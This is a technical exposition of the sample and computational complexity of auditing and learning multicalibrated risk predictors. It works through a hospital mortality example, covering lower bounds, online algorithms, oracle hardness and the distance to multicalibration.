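This construction cannot produce a much stronger lower bound for plain testing, because an auditor who knows the kinds of patient can detect the errors with on the order of √(Jd)/β² patients by applying the earlier pair-based test within each kind. A stronger bound would need a different pair of worlds, perhaps ones in which the auditor must also accept small errors. Tolerating small errors may increase the number of samples needed as much here as it does in distribution testing, with estimation needing close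 to the upper bounds and plain testing far fewer. Okoroafor lists the gaps for estimating both errors as open problems.

### Every predictor in a class at once

All the sample sizes so far assume that the hospital fixed its score before the auditor drew the sample. Shabat and colleagues study a stronger requirement, called uniform convergence. The sample must be large enough that, for every predictor in a class H at the same time, the observed gap in every sufficiently large cell is within ε of the true gap. For a finite class, they prove that

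n = 8/(γψε²) · ln(8|G||H|/(δλ))

samples are enough, where λ is the width of the score intervals.

Auditing one fixed score is the case |H| = 1. Suppose each of 1,000 groups contains at least 10% of patients, each cell contains at least 5% of its group, and ε = λ = 0.05. For a success probability of 2/3, the formula gives 8.4 million patients for one predictor and 21.6 million for a class of a billion predictors. The formula's constants are loose, and the earlier calculation, with 2,340 patients in every cell, gives about 470,000 patients for a single predictor.

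The larger guarantee is for someone who chooses a predictor after looking at the data. The class of all predictors includes one that gives each sampled patient a score equal to that patient's own outcome and everyone else an arbitrary score. If no patient appears twice, its observed gaps are all zero, but its true gaps can be large. With continuous records, no finite sample gives uniform convergence for this class. But if we choose any single predictor with 20 values before seeing the data, about 17,500 patients are enough to estimate its summed error on 1,000 groups to within 0.05.

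For infinite classes, Shabat and colleagues measure richness by the graph dimension. This is the largest number of inputs for which some fixed assignment of scores has the following property: for every subset of the inputs, a predictor in the class agrees with the assignment on exactly that subset. If this dimension is D and the predictors use k possible scores, on the order of

(D + log(|G|k/δ))/(γψ²ε²)

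samples are enough. The extra factor of 1/ψ comes from the proof, which treats the death rate in a cell as a ratio. The numerator is the fraction of the group who have the score and die, and the denominator is the fraction who have the score. The denominator may be as small as ψ, so the auditor must know both fractions to within about ψε/3. The result covers a finite list of groups, and Shabat and colleagues left infinite families of bounded VC dimension for future work. Okoroafor's upper bounds cover such families, but only for one fixed predictor.

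Uniform convergence also doesn't guarantee that a class contains a good predictor. It ensures that the observed and true errors are close, but both may be large. Learning doesn't require uniform convergence, and Collina and colleagues show that on the order of 1/ε³ samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to learn a predictor with summed error at most ε.

An auditor needs a guarantee of this kind if the hospital uses the audit data to choose its score. Suppose the hospital submits 50 versions and keeps the one with the smallest measured error. The sample must then give accurate results for all 50, because the chosen version's measured error may be small only by chance. For the summed error in the example, the union bound adds ln 50 to the bracket and raises the requirement from 17,500 patients to about 20,600. If the hospital keeps adjusting the score in response to each result, there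 is no fixed list of versions to count, and the simplest remedy is to audit the final score on new patients.

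## Is checking a predictor easier than learning a calibrated one?

Without groups, learning a calibrated predictor is easier than checking one. A hospital can estimate its overall death rate and use it as every patient's score. The ECE of this constant score is the distance between the estimate and the true rate. By Chebyshev's inequality, a sample of 3/(4ε²) patients is enough for the ECE to be below ε with probability at least 2/3, which is 300 patients for ε = 0.05. But no finite sample is enough to test the ECE of every continuous score the hospital might already use.

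In property testing, checking is usually no harder than learning, because a tester can run a learner and check its output on a few fresh examples. This works only if the learner's output approximates the object under test. An auditor of calibration already has the score and needs to find out how outcomes depend on it, which a constant predictor equal to the death rate doesn't show. Comparing the score with that constant can show that the score is close to calibrated, but not that it is far from calibrated. If the score differs from the death rate by 0.02 on average, it is within 0.02 of a calibrated predictor. A useful score differs by much more, because it separates high-risk patients from the rest.

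Testing is easier than learning, as is usual, if learning means finding the true death rate at each of t scores. Learning in that sense takes about √t times as many patients as testing.

### Why groups make learning harder

A constant score fails when two groups have different death rates. With a short list of groups, the hospital can still learn a calibrated score from relatively few patients. Three overlapping groups sort patients into at most eight classes. If the hospital scores each class with its observed death rate, the average error is about ½√(8/n), or 0.05 for 800 patients, and the summed error (the largest group-weighted ECE) is no larger. Ten groups can produce 1,024 classes, which would take about 100,000 patients for the same average error, and with 1,000 groups the classes can outnumber the patients.

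*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* shows that once the number of groups exceeds a certain power of log(1/ε), learning a predictor with a summed error of at most ε can take on the order of 1/ε³ samples, up to logarithmic factors. That many samples are also enough if the number of groups is at most polynomial in 1/ε. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this means 8,000 patients for ε = 0.05 and a million for ε = 0.01, compared with 400 and 10,000 for a constant score without groups.

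The lower bound uses a population in which a learner can achieve a small multicalibration error only by finding nearly every patient's true risk. The population has m equally common kinds of patient, with m slightly below 1/ε. True risk rises in steps from one kind to the next, and a hidden bit for each kind shifts its risk by an amount on the order of 1/m.

Among the patients who receive a score of v, the score is too high for every kind below some cutoff and too low for every kind above it, because the risks rise from one kind to the next. The average distance between v and the true risk is therefore a signed average of the errors, with weight +1 below the cutoff and −1 above it. If an auditor could use a different cutoff group for each score, a small error on all of these groups would mean that the scores are close to the true risks.

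The summed error must use the same group for all scores, so the proof cannot take the cutoffs as groups directly. It divides the kinds below each cutoff into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and approximates each block by a weighted combination of groups from a small common list. For any cutoff, the weights add up to at most on the order of log m, so the average distance between scores and true risks is at most about log m times the summed error.

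If this distance is well below 1/m, we can read off nearly all the hidden bits from the predictor. The possible bit patterns form an error-correcting code, so we can recover the rest by finding the nearest pattern in the code. By the coin-flip argument, finding one bit takes on the order of m² patients of that kind. There are m kinds, so the total is on the order of m³ patients.

A predictor needs still more samples when it must describe more than one feature of the outcome. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, consider k linked properties, such as the mean, variance and skewness of a patient's length of stay. The kinds of patient now form a k-dimensional grid with about 1/εᵏ points, each of which still takes about 1/ε² samples, so the rate is ε^(−(k+2)). For ε = 0.05, this gives 3.2 million samples for three properties,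 compared with 8,000 for one.

### Learning from one patient at a time

The matching algorithm treats the sample as a stream. It assigns each patient a score that is a multiple of 1/K before it receives the outcome. The summed error over the stream is the largest of |G| · 2^(K+1) signed sums, one for each group and each choice of signs. The algorithm gives each sum a weight that grows exponentially with the sum's current size, so the largest sums soon have most of the weight.

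For a new patient, these weights combine into one coefficient a_v for each possible score v. If the algorithm announces v and the outcome is y, the weighted violation grows by a_v(v − y). Okoroafor describes a rule for keeping this growth small whatever the outcome, which goes back to a calibration algorithm that Foster and Vohra published in 1998:

- If the coefficient at 0 is at least 0, announce 0, because 0 − y is never positive.
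- Otherwise, if the coefficient at 1 is at most 0, announce 1, because 1 − y is never negative.
- Otherwise, the coefficients change sign between two neighbouring scores. Choose between these two at random, with probabilities that make the average coefficient zero.

In the third case the two scores differ by only 1/K, so the weighted violation grows by at most the order of 1/K on average. After T patients, the summed error per patient is at most on the order of

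1/K + √((K + log|G|)/T).

The second term comes from tracking so many sums at once. When there are few groups, setting K to about T^(1/3) makes both terms about T^(−1/3), which gives the rate 1/ε³.

Each patient's scoring rule depends only on earlier patients, so every new patient is a fresh test of the current rule. The error on the stream is therefore close to the rules' average error on the whole population. The final predictor picks one of the T rules at random for each new patient. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* converts earlier guarantees to the summed error. Under that conversion, the original 2018 algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues needs about ε^(−7) samples, and several later randomized algorithms need about ε^(−4).

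### Giving each patient a fixed score

A randomized predictor can give different scores to two patients with identical records. The hospital could prevent this by drawing a score once for each record and reusing it, but doing so can destroy calibration. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives an example. Half of the patients share a record that makes survival certain, and the other half share one that makes death certain. Patients with the first record receive a score of 1/3 with probability 2/3 and otherwise 2/3, while patients with the second receive 2/3 with probability 2/3 and otherwise 1/3. The predictor is calibrated because one third of the patients who receive 1/3 die, as do two thirds of those who receive 2/3. But if each record gets a fixed score of 1/3 or 2/3, the ECE is at least 1/6. Using each record's average score, 4/9 or 5/9,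 gives an ECE of 4/9.

The example depends on records that many patients share. The effects of the fixed coin tosses average out if every record is rare, and we can estimate a common record's death rate directly from the sample. But with 1/ε³ samples, some records are too common for the first approach and too rare for the second. Fixing the coins is safe when each record makes up at most about ε³ of the population. Estimating a death rate to within ε takes about 1/ε² patients with the same record, so that record must make up about ε of the population. For ε = 0.05, these shares are about 0.01% and 5%.

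To produce fixed rather than random scores, Noarov and Roth use part of the sample to compute a confidence interval for the death rate at each record. The interval is narrow for common records and runs from 0 to 1 for rare ones. The online algorithm may then output only scores in or next to the interval. The more common a record is, the less its score can vary, and the less harm fixing its coin toss can do. With continuous records, most new patients have a record that the sample does not contain, so they sort another part of the sample and use one coin toss for each gap between consecutive records. The method needs on the order of (1/ε + log|G|)/ε² samples, so fixed scores require at most logarithmic factors more samples than random ones. The best earlier method with fixed scores needed about ε^(−6) samples.

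Random scores do need fewer samples than fixed ones under a weaker requirement. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) requires only that the score be calibrated overall and that its average error within each group, weighted by the group's size, be small. With few groups, the number of samples needed scales as ε^(−5/2) for random scores and ε^(−8/3) for fixed ones. Ignoring constants and logarithms, these are about 100,000 and 215,000 samples at ε = 0.01, compared with a million for full multicalibration.

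The randomized method rounds each score to one of two neighbouring grid points while preserving its average, so the rounding does not affect the group averages. With a suitable grid of m intervals, the effects of rounding on overall calibration nearly cancel between neighbouring intervals, leaving an error of about 1/m² instead of 1/m. Balancing this against a sampling error of √(m/n) gives an error of about n^(−2/5), so reaching error ε takes about ε^(−5/2) samples.

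### When there are too many groups to list

These algorithms keep a weight for every group, which is impossible if the family contains, say, all small decision trees over a patient's record. An algorithm can avoid storing these group weights by using an ERM (empirical risk minimization) oracle, a subroutine that takes patients with positive or negative weights and returns the group whose patients' weights have the largest sum. Okoroafor gives an algorithm that accesses the family only through such an oracle and learns from on the order of d/ε³ samples, where d is the VC dimension of the family.

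The main obstacle is that each of the 2^(K+1) sign patterns would need its own search for the worst group. Okoroafor replaces them with fewer than 4(K+1) fixed patterns from a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s with orthogonal columns. For K = 20, there are 64 patterns instead of about two million. For any list of gaps, at least one of the fixed patterns gives a signed sum no smaller than the total absolute gap divided by √(K+1). To make up for this factor, the algorithm must reduce the signed sums to about ε/√K. With K near 1/ε, this multiplies the number of samples needed by about 1/ε, from d/ε² to d/ε³.

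If d lies between about 1/ε and some power of 1/ε, no learner that makes only polynomially many oracle calls can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. The proof again gives each kind of patient a hidden bit. A few groups in the family match these bits up to simple sign changes, and any one of them would nearly reveal the answer. But the family also contains a huge number of random groups, and for any weights a learner could choose without knowing the bits, one of the random groups almost always has at least as large a sum as the matching groups. The oracle then returns the random group, so the learner must find the bits from patients.

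For ε = 0.01 and d = 10,000, the oracle rate is 10 billion samples, about a hundred times as many as a learner needs if it can examine the family directly. This result limits what learners can do through the oracle, but it does not prove that any explicitly described family is hard, because the description would reveal the bits.

### Learning and estimation compared

The table omits constants and logarithms. It compares learning a calibrated predictor with estimating the error of a given predictor that takes about 1/ε values. The minimum for learning with the summed error comes from finite families, with log|G| in place of d. The estimation bounds come from the earlier analysis of audits over a family of groups.

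| Task | Enough samples | Known minimum | With polynomially many oracle calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn, summed error | ε^(−3) + d/ε² | ε^(−3) + d/ε² | d/ε³ |
| Estimate, summed error | ε^(−3) + d/ε² | ε^(−2.5) + √d/ε² | d/ε², but only to within a factor of about 1/√ε |
| Learn, swap error | d/ε³ | d/ε³ | d/ε⁴ |
| Estimate, swap error | d/ε³ | √d/ε^2.5 | d/ε³ |

For ε = 0.01 and d = 100, two million samples are enough either to learn a predictor with a small summed error or to estimate that error. For the swap error, 100 million are enough for either task. Learning therefore loses the advantage it had without groups. Groups raise the number of samples needed for learning from ε^(−2) to ε^(−3), while the best general bound for estimating the ECE of a score with 1/ε values was already about ε^(−3). A better test could still make checking take fewer samples than learning, because the known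 lower bounds for estimation at these values are only 200,000 samples for the summed error and a million for the swap error.

Learning takes more samples under the swap error because each score can have its own group. Okoroafor proves the lower bound with the same kind of population as for audits, this time with about 1/ε blocks of d kinds of patient whose errors cancel in pairs. A learner can keep the summed error small by giving each block a single score, but to keep the swap error small it must find most of the roughly d/ε hidden errors, each of which takes about 1/ε² samples.

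Computationally, the swap error is also easier to handle than the summed error in auditing, but harder in learning. An auditor can compute a sample's swap error with only two oracle calls per score, one for the largest positive gap and one for the largest negative gap. Okoroafor's oracle algorithm for learning needs about 1/ε times as many samples for the swap error as for the summed error.

### How an auditor becomes a learner

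Anyone who can find violated groups can also learn a multicalibrated predictor. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues start with some predictor, find a cell (the members of a group who share a score) where it is miscalibrated, correct the scores there and repeat. We can bound the number of rounds more easily if each round corrects a whole group:

1. Give every patient a score of 0.5.
2. Ask the auditor for a group with a summed error of at least ε, and for the direction of the error at each score.
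3. Among the members of that group, raise the scores that are too low by ε and lower those that are too high by ε, keeping all scores between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat until the auditor finds no such group.

Each round reduces the average squared error. If a patient's residual is r = y − f(x) and we raise the score by δ, the squared error falls by

r² − (r − δ)² = 2δr − δ².

Here δ is +ε or −ε for members of the group and 0 for everyone else. Averaged over all patients, the first term is 2ε times the group's summed error, or at least 2ε². The second term is at most ε², so the squared error falls by at least ε². Keeping the scores between 0 and 1 can only reduce it further. Okoroafor states the contrapositive, that if no correction of this form would lower the squared error by more than ε², the summed error is at most ε.

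The squared error cannot keep falling, because it equals the unavoidable variation in the outcomes plus the mean squared distance between the scores and the true risks. That distance is at most 1/4 when every score is 0.5, so the loop must stop within 1/(4ε²) rounds, or 100 rounds for ε = 0.05. All scores remain multiples of 0.05, so the number of distinct scores does not grow.

The maximum number of rounds is much larger for the worst gap in any cell. Suppose every group contains at least a fraction γ of the population, and a violated cell contains at least a fraction α² of its group and has a gap of at least α. Correcting the cell lowers the squared error by at least γα⁴, so there can be at most 1/(4γα⁴) rounds. For γ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, this is 400,000.

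A hospital can also start from its existing score instead of 0.5. Every correction lowers the squared error, so the hospital can calibrate its score on the groups without giving up accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, for any set of predictors, there is a multicalibrated predictor whose mean squared distance from the true risks is less than 6α above that of the best predictor in the set.

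With finite data, the auditor can only estimate the signed sums. Suppose each audit estimates all of them to within ε/4 and reports a group only if its estimate is at least 3ε/4. The true signed sum is then at least ε/2, so a step of ε/2 lowers the squared error by at least ε²/4. For ε = 0.05, the loop runs for at most 400 rounds. With 1,000 groups and a fresh sample for every audit, the earlier union bound gives a sample size of about 540,000 patients per audit, or about 220 million in total. In general, this approach needs on the order of ε^(−5) samples for a modest number of groups, while the online algorithm needs on the order of ε^(−3).

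The loop keeps adjusting the score in response to the results, so it cannot safely reuse one sample without further precautions. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues answer the loop's queries in a differentially private way, which limits how much any one patient's data can affect the answers and so keeps the loop from overfitting the sample. For their definition, on the order of log|G|/(α^5.5 γ^1.5) samples are enough.

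### Finding a violated group

For a large family of groups, the auditor's search is the difficult step, and it is a form of weak agnostic learning. A weak agnostic learner receives examples with labels between −1 and 1, from any source. If some group in the family has a correlation (average product) of at least ρ with the labels, the learner must return a function h, also between −1 and 1, whose correlation with the labels is at least some smaller positive number τ.

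To find a group whose members' death rate is above their score v, the auditor gives each patient with that score the label y − v and everyone else the label 0. A group's correlation with these labels is its gap at v, weighted by the size of the cell. For scores that are too high, the auditor flips the sign of the labels. The loop can use the function h even if h is not a group in the family, because raising the scores at v by τh(x) lowers the squared error by at least 2τ² − τ² = τ², by the same calculation as before.

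Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove the converse: an algorithm for multicalibration gives a weak agnostic learner. The argument is short if we assume exact calibration on every group and on the whole population. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and let g be a function that is +1 on some group and −1 elsewhere, with correlation ρ with the labels. We learn a multicalibrated predictor f of the probability that the label is +1, and rescale it to h = 2f − 1. Inside and outside the group, h has the same average as the labels, so its correlation with g is also ρ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of h² is at least ρ². Because f is calibrated overall, that average equals the correlation between h and the labels, which is therefore at least ρ², or 0.04 when ρ = 0.2.

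Multicalibration is about as hard to compute as weak agnostic learning, which is hard for many families of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some families take time at least |G|ᵗ for some constant t > 0. Kearns and colleagues (2018), working independently, call the search for a violated group "auditing". Their fairness conditions compare rates of decisions or errors between groups instead of calibration, but Okoroafor reports that they found the same equivalence with weak agnostic learning.

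Predicting how large a score's errors will be turns out to be a closely related problem. If a score f is the true risk, the expected squared error is f(1 − f). The actual squared error differs from this by

(y − f)² − f(1 − f) = (1 − 2f)(y − f).

Suppose someone can predict from a patient's record when the squared error (y − f)² will exceed f(1 − f), its expected value if the score f is correct. That prediction, multiplied by 1 − 2f, correlates with the residual y − f, which exposes a failure of multicalibration for a suitable family. Conversely, if patients with a score of 0.3 in some group have a death rate of 0.4, their average squared error is 0.25 instead of the expected 0.21, so knowing the group improves the prediction of the loss. (At a score of exactly 1/2, the squared error is always 1/4, so there is nothing to predict.) *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Okoroafor, Gollakota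 and colleagues, 2025) proves that nontrivial loss prediction is equivalent to auditing for multicalibration.

### Why the total error can be harder to compute

Okoroafor proves that even with a fast oracle, computing the summed error of a given predictor can be hard. A small example shows the difficulty. A hospital has three departments of equal size, and within each department all patients have the same true risk:

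| Department | True risk | Share with score 1/3 | Share with score 2/3 | Share with score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| B | 5/6 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Any set of departments is a group, and as in Okoroafor's definition, members have weight +1 and all other patients −1. Each department has one score that is too low and one that is too high, and each error contributes 1/36. At a score of 1/3, the errors of A and C have the same sign, so they add up only if A and C have the same weight. At a score of 1, the same is true of B and C. At 2/3, the score is too high for A and too low for B, so their errors add up only if A and B have opposite weights. No choice of weights meets all three conditions, and the best choices meet two, which gives a summed error of 4/36, or 0.11. The weights may differ between scores for the swap error, so it is 6/36,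 or 0.17.

With many scores and departments, this becomes the MAX-CUT problem of dividing the points of a network into two sides so that as many links as possible run between them. Each score is a point, each department is a link between its two wrong scores, and the sign that the auditor chooses for a score is its side. A department contributes only if its two scores have opposite signs. For a network with n points and L links, the summed error is the largest possible number of links between the sides, divided by 2nL. Here that number is 2, and 2/(2 × 3 × 3) is again 0.11.

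Approximating MAX-CUT to within a certain constant factor is NP-hard. So unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomized algorithm, no efficient algorithm can estimate the summed error to within some constant factor close to 1, or to within c/m for a score with m values and some constant c. The ERM oracle runs in linear time for this family because the best weight for each department depends only on its own patients, but it does not help with this estimate. Okoroafor's oracle algorithm learns efficiently for the same family, so learning a multicalibrated predictor is computationally easier in this case than measuring the error of a given one.

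This does not contradict the equivalence between auditing and weak agnostic learning, because the equivalence requires finding only one violation. The summed error is a sum of m gaps for some group, so if it is at least ε, at least one of those gaps is ε/m or more. Two oracle calls at each score find a gap at least that large, which is enough for a correction. A learner does not have to find the largest total violation, because it can make more corrections later. When no single gap exceeds ε/m, the summed error is at most ε. An estimator, by contrast, must report the total for the score it is given, and that total could be anywhere from one to m times the largest single gap.

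If the score takes few values, an auditor can try every sign pattern. This takes about two million oracle calls for 21 values, but more than 10³⁰ for 101. With 101 values, the auditor can instead use 256 Hadamard patterns to estimate the error to within a factor of about 10, apart from sampling error, or compute the swap error with 202 calls. The swap error is never smaller than the summed error, so if the swap error is low, the summed error is low too, although estimating the swap error may take more patients.

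## Can an auditor measure how far a predictor is from being calibrated on every group?

The summed error and the swap error add up the gaps between scores and outcomes, but they do not measure how much a hospital would have to change its scores to make them calibrated on every group. For a single population, the distance to calibration measures this change. Derhake, Devic and colleagues (2026) extend this distance to groups in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*. They find that no finite sample is enough to test the most natural extension, even with two large groups and three kinds of patient.

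### Two ways to extend the distance

The worst-group distance treats each group separately:

wd(f) = max over groups S of P(S) · dCE(f on S),

where P(S) is the group's share of all patients and dCE is the distance to calibration among its members. The weight P(S) keeps a tiny group from determining the result. Each group may have its own nearest calibrated predictor, and these predictors may disagree about patients who belong to several groups.

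The distance to multicalibration requires a single predictor for everyone:

dMC(f) = min E|f(x) − g(x)|,

where the minimum runs over all predictors g that are calibrated on every group. At least one such predictor always exists, because the true risks are calibrated on any group. The distance to multicalibration is never smaller than the worst-group distance.

An auditor would want a measure that is small only when a small change to the score would make it calibrated on every group. The measure must also change little when the true risks change slightly, or the auditor can't estimate it from a finite sample. The distance to multicalibration has only the first property, and the worst-group distance has only the second.

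### Three kinds of patient

Suppose two drugs save lives only in combination. One third of patients take only drug A and have a death rate of 0.8, one third take both drugs and have a death rate of 0.2, and one third take only drug B and have a death rate of 0.8 + α, where α is between 0 and 0.2. The two groups are everyone who takes drug A and everyone who takes drug B, so patients on both drugs belong to both. The hospital gives every patient a score of 0.5.

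A predictor is calibrated on the drug A group exactly when it gives both kinds of patient the same score, their average risk of 0.5, or gives them their true risks of 0.8 and 0.2. On the drug B group, the two possibilities are 0.5 + α/2 for both kinds, or the true risks of 0.2 and 0.8 + α.

Patients on both drugs need a score that fits both groups. If α = 0, a score of 0.5 does, so the hospital's score is calibrated on both groups and its distance to multicalibration is 0. If α is positive, the drug A group allows 0.5 or 0.2 for these patients and the drug B group allows 0.5 + α/2 or 0.2. Only 0.2 fits both. The true risks are then the only multicalibrated predictor, and the distance is

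(0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 + α)/3 = 0.3 + α/3.

We can also picture each predictor as a point in a cube, with one coordinate for each kind of patient. The predictors calibrated on the drug A group form two parallel lines, because the score for patients who take only drug B can take any value. The predictors calibrated on the drug B group form two more lines. The lines for the merged scores cross when α = 0, and otherwise their closest points are α/2 apart.

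The two-point argument completes the proof. With a million patients, a tester that accepts the score with probability 2/3 at α = 0 also accepts it with probability at least 0.63 at α = 10⁻⁷, where it should accept with probability at most 1/3. For a larger sample, we can choose a smaller α.

The proof holds even if the auditor sees every patient's record and can query the score on any input. With a single population and three kinds of patient, that access would make the distance to calibration easy to estimate. Qiao proves that this distance differs between two populations by at most five times their total variation distance, so learning the population accurately is enough to estimate it. Here the two populations are only α/3 apart in total variation distance, yet the distance to multicalibration differs between them by more than 0.3.

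The ECE is also discontinuous, but it jumps when the predictions change slightly. When the predictions change, the distance to multicalibration changes by no more than their average change. It jumps only when the true risks change.

### A different predictor for each group

The worst-group distance does not jump when the true risks change slightly. Within one group, a calibrated predictor's values are averages of true risks, so they also change only slightly. In the example, the score of 0.5 is calibrated on the drug A group and off by α/2 on the drug B group, which contains two thirds of patients, so the worst-group distance is α/3.

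However, a score can have a small worst-group distance even when no small change would calibrate it on every group at once. Suppose α = 0.12 and the scores are 0.5 for patients on drug A only, 0.53 for those on both drugs and 0.56 for those on drug B only. Lowering 0.53 to 0.5 would calibrate the score on the drug A group, and raising it to 0.56 would calibrate it on the drug B group. Either change moves the scores of a third of patients by 0.03, so the worst-group distance is 0.01.

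No small change improves on this, because moving 0.53 towards one target moves it away from the other. Any predictor with a worst-group distance below 0.01 must be within 0.02 of the true risks on average. The current scores differ from the true risks by 0.33 on average, so every such predictor is at least 0.31 from the current scores. Derhake and colleagues prove in general that a score can have an arbitrarily small worst-group distance while every predictor that halves that distance is a constant distance away from the score. They note that algorithms can still make group errors as small as we like, because they do not limit how much the scores change.

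With many groups, the two distances can differ even more. *From Fairness to Infinity* (Dwork, Hays and colleagues, 2024) considers a sequence in which every patient is a separate group and a fair coin decides each outcome. If 1,000 patients all get a score of 0.5, the worst-group distance is 0.0005. The only predictor that is calibrated on every group predicts each patient's actual outcome, so the distance to multicalibration is 0.5. The paper also gives an online algorithm that keeps the worst-group distance after T patients on the order of √(m/T), where m is the largest number of groups that any patient belongs to, but no algorithm can keep the distance to multicalibration small in the coin-toss sequence.

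With many classes, a small projected smooth calibration error means that the predicted probability of each set of classes is close to some calibrated predictor. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum note that these calibrated predictors need not be consistent with one another across different sets.

### Does the jump come from demanding perfection?

Perfect calibration is arguably more than any hospital needs. At α = 10⁻⁷, the score of 0.5 is too low for the drug B group by only 5 × 10⁻⁸. The auditor could instead measure the distance to the nearest predictor whose worst-group distance is at most some tolerance τ, such as 0.01. The hospital's score would then pass unchanged at α = 10⁻⁷.

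But the tolerance only moves the jump. At α = 0.12, the scores 0.5, 0.53 and 0.56 just meet the tolerance of 0.01, and they differ from the hospital's score by 0.03 on average. If α is any larger, no nearby predictor meets the tolerance, and the distance rises to about 0.32. In general, for a tolerance of τ, the jump occurs at α = 12τ, and no finite sample can show which side of that value the true α is on.

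The jump stops being an obstacle if the auditor also leaves a gap between the tolerances for accepting and rejecting. The test would have to accept when some predictor near the score has a worst-group distance of at most τ, and reject when no nearby predictor has one of at most 2τ. A predictor that meets τ under one set of true risks meets 2τ under all sufficiently similar risks, so the auditor can decide by learning the population accurately enough. With finitely many kinds of patient, this takes a finite sample, though possibly a very large one. The objection is therefore right that the impossibility depends on an exact requirement, but a fixed nonzero tolerance is also an exact requirement.

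### Weaker requirements

Relaxing multicalibration itself does not necessarily help. Derhake and colleagues show that the distances to low-degree multicalibration and to calibrated multiaccuracy have similar jumps.

Low-degree multicalibration weights the errors in each group by low powers of the score and requires the weighted averages to be zero, rather than checking every score separately. Suppose we require only that the errors average to zero in each group, and that the errors multiplied by the score do too. In the drug A group, the first condition forces the scores to be 0.5 + s and 0.5 − s for some s. The second becomes 2s(0.3 − s) = 0, so s is 0 or 0.3. These are the same two options as before, and the same holds for the drug B group, so the jump remains.

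Calibrated multiaccuracy requires the score to be calibrated overall and correct on average within each group. We can show the jump by adding a fourth kind of patient, who takes neither drug and has a death rate of 0.2, and making all four kinds equally common. At α = 0, a score of 0.5 for everyone meets every condition. If α is positive and patients on both drugs get a score of b, matching the averages requires scores of 1 − b for drug A only, 1 + α − b for drug B only and b for neither drug. If b were 0.5, three kinds of patient would share a score of 0.5 but have a combined death rate of 0.4. Setting b to 0.5 + α/2 fails in the same way, which leaves only b = 0.2, where the scores equal the true risks. The distance from a score of 0.5 for everyone therefore jumps from 0 to 0.3 + α/4.

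Adding the whole population and the complement of each group to the family does not help, as the same four kinds of patient show. The score of 0.5 is still calibrated on every group in the larger family at α = 0, and for positive α, extra conditions cannot allow more predictors. Derhake and colleagues prove that such jumps also occur in arbitrarily large domains.

Multiaccuracy, which requires only the correct average in each group, avoids the jump. In the three-drug-pattern example, raising the score for patients who take only drug B from 0.5 to 0.5 + α achieves multiaccuracy, so the distance is at most α/3. The conditions are linear, so a linear program can compute the distance from the group averages and the share of each kind of patient.

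Correcting small biases can still require large changes to the predictor. Derhake and colleagues use the Fibonacci sequence to construct k overlapping groups in which correcting one bias creates another. When the worst group's bias is ε, reducing it to ε/6 requires an average change on the order of ε · 1.27ᵏ. For 30 groups, the last factor is about 1,400. It is an open question whether an auditor can measure the distance to multiaccuracy with reasonable amounts of data and computation.

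### Calibration on every intersection

Derhake and colleagues remove the jumps by replacing the distance at the true risks with the largest distance at any risks within η of them, then letting η shrink to zero. At α = 0, this smoothed distance is 0.3, because the original distance is just above 0.3 for every small positive α.

They prove that if each patient belongs to at least one group, the smoothed distance equals the distance to the nearest predictor that is calibrated on every group and every intersection of groups. In the example, the intersection is the set of patients on both drugs, and a predictor calibrated on it must give them a score of 0.2, whatever α is. The table compares the distances for the hospital's score of 0.5.

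| α | Worst-group distance | Distance to multicalibration | Distance with intersections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00003 | 0.30003 | 0.30003 |
| 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

If the groups don't include their intersections, a predictor can be multicalibrated and still be wrong for patients on both drugs, as long as opposite errors elsewhere in each group cancel this error exactly. A tiny change in the true risks usually destroys the cancellation, so the distance to multicalibration can be smaller than the distance with intersections included only when the true risks lie in a set of measure zero.

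The intersections divide the population into patterns of membership, such as "drug A but not drug B". A predictor is calibrated on all intersections exactly when it is calibrated within each pattern. For example, if the errors at some score add up to zero among everyone on drug A and among everyone on both drugs, they must also add up to zero among those on drug A only. The patterns do not overlap, so we can correct each one independently, and the distance is a weighted sum:

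distance with intersections = Σ over patterns J of P(J) · dCE(f on J).

Each term changes gradually with the true risks, so the sum does too. The sum can differ from the distance to the true risks, because a score equal to the average risk of patients with the same pattern is calibrated within that pattern even if their individual risks differ.

The repair makes the requirement stricter. At α = 0, the hospital's score is perfectly multicalibrated on the two original groups, but its distance is 0.3 when intersections are included. Patients on both drugs have a score of 0.5 and a risk of 0.2, so a hospital that cares about them would want the audit to find this error. If the hospital cares only about the two groups' averages, the repaired distance is too strict.

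### Five groups and thirty groups

Five groups produce at most 31 patterns of membership, not counting patients who belong to none. An auditor can estimate the lower distance to calibration within each pattern and take the average, weighted by each pattern's share of patients. For ℓ patterns and n patients, the sampling error is on the order of √(ℓ/n), because patterns with few patients have noisy estimates but little weight in the average. Estimating the average to within 0.05 for 31 patterns therefore takes on the order of 31/0.05², or 12,400 patients.

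Derhake and colleagues prove a much looser bound of ℓ⁴/(ε²γ) patients, up to a logarithmic factor, where γ is the share of patients with the least common pattern. For 31 equally common patterns and ε = 1/31, ℓ⁴/(ε²γ) is about 28 billion, while ℓ/ε² is about 30,000.

The average of the lower distances never exceeds the distance with intersections, but it can be much smaller, as it can for a single population. To show that the distance is small, the auditor can instead compute an upper bound, the binned ECE plus the bin width, within each pattern. With 20 bins, there are 620 combinations of pattern and bin. If the score is calibrated within every pattern, chance alone produces an average binned error of at most ½√(620/n), which is 0.05 for 62,000 patients. Adding the bin width of 0.05 gives an upper bound of about 0.1 on the distance.

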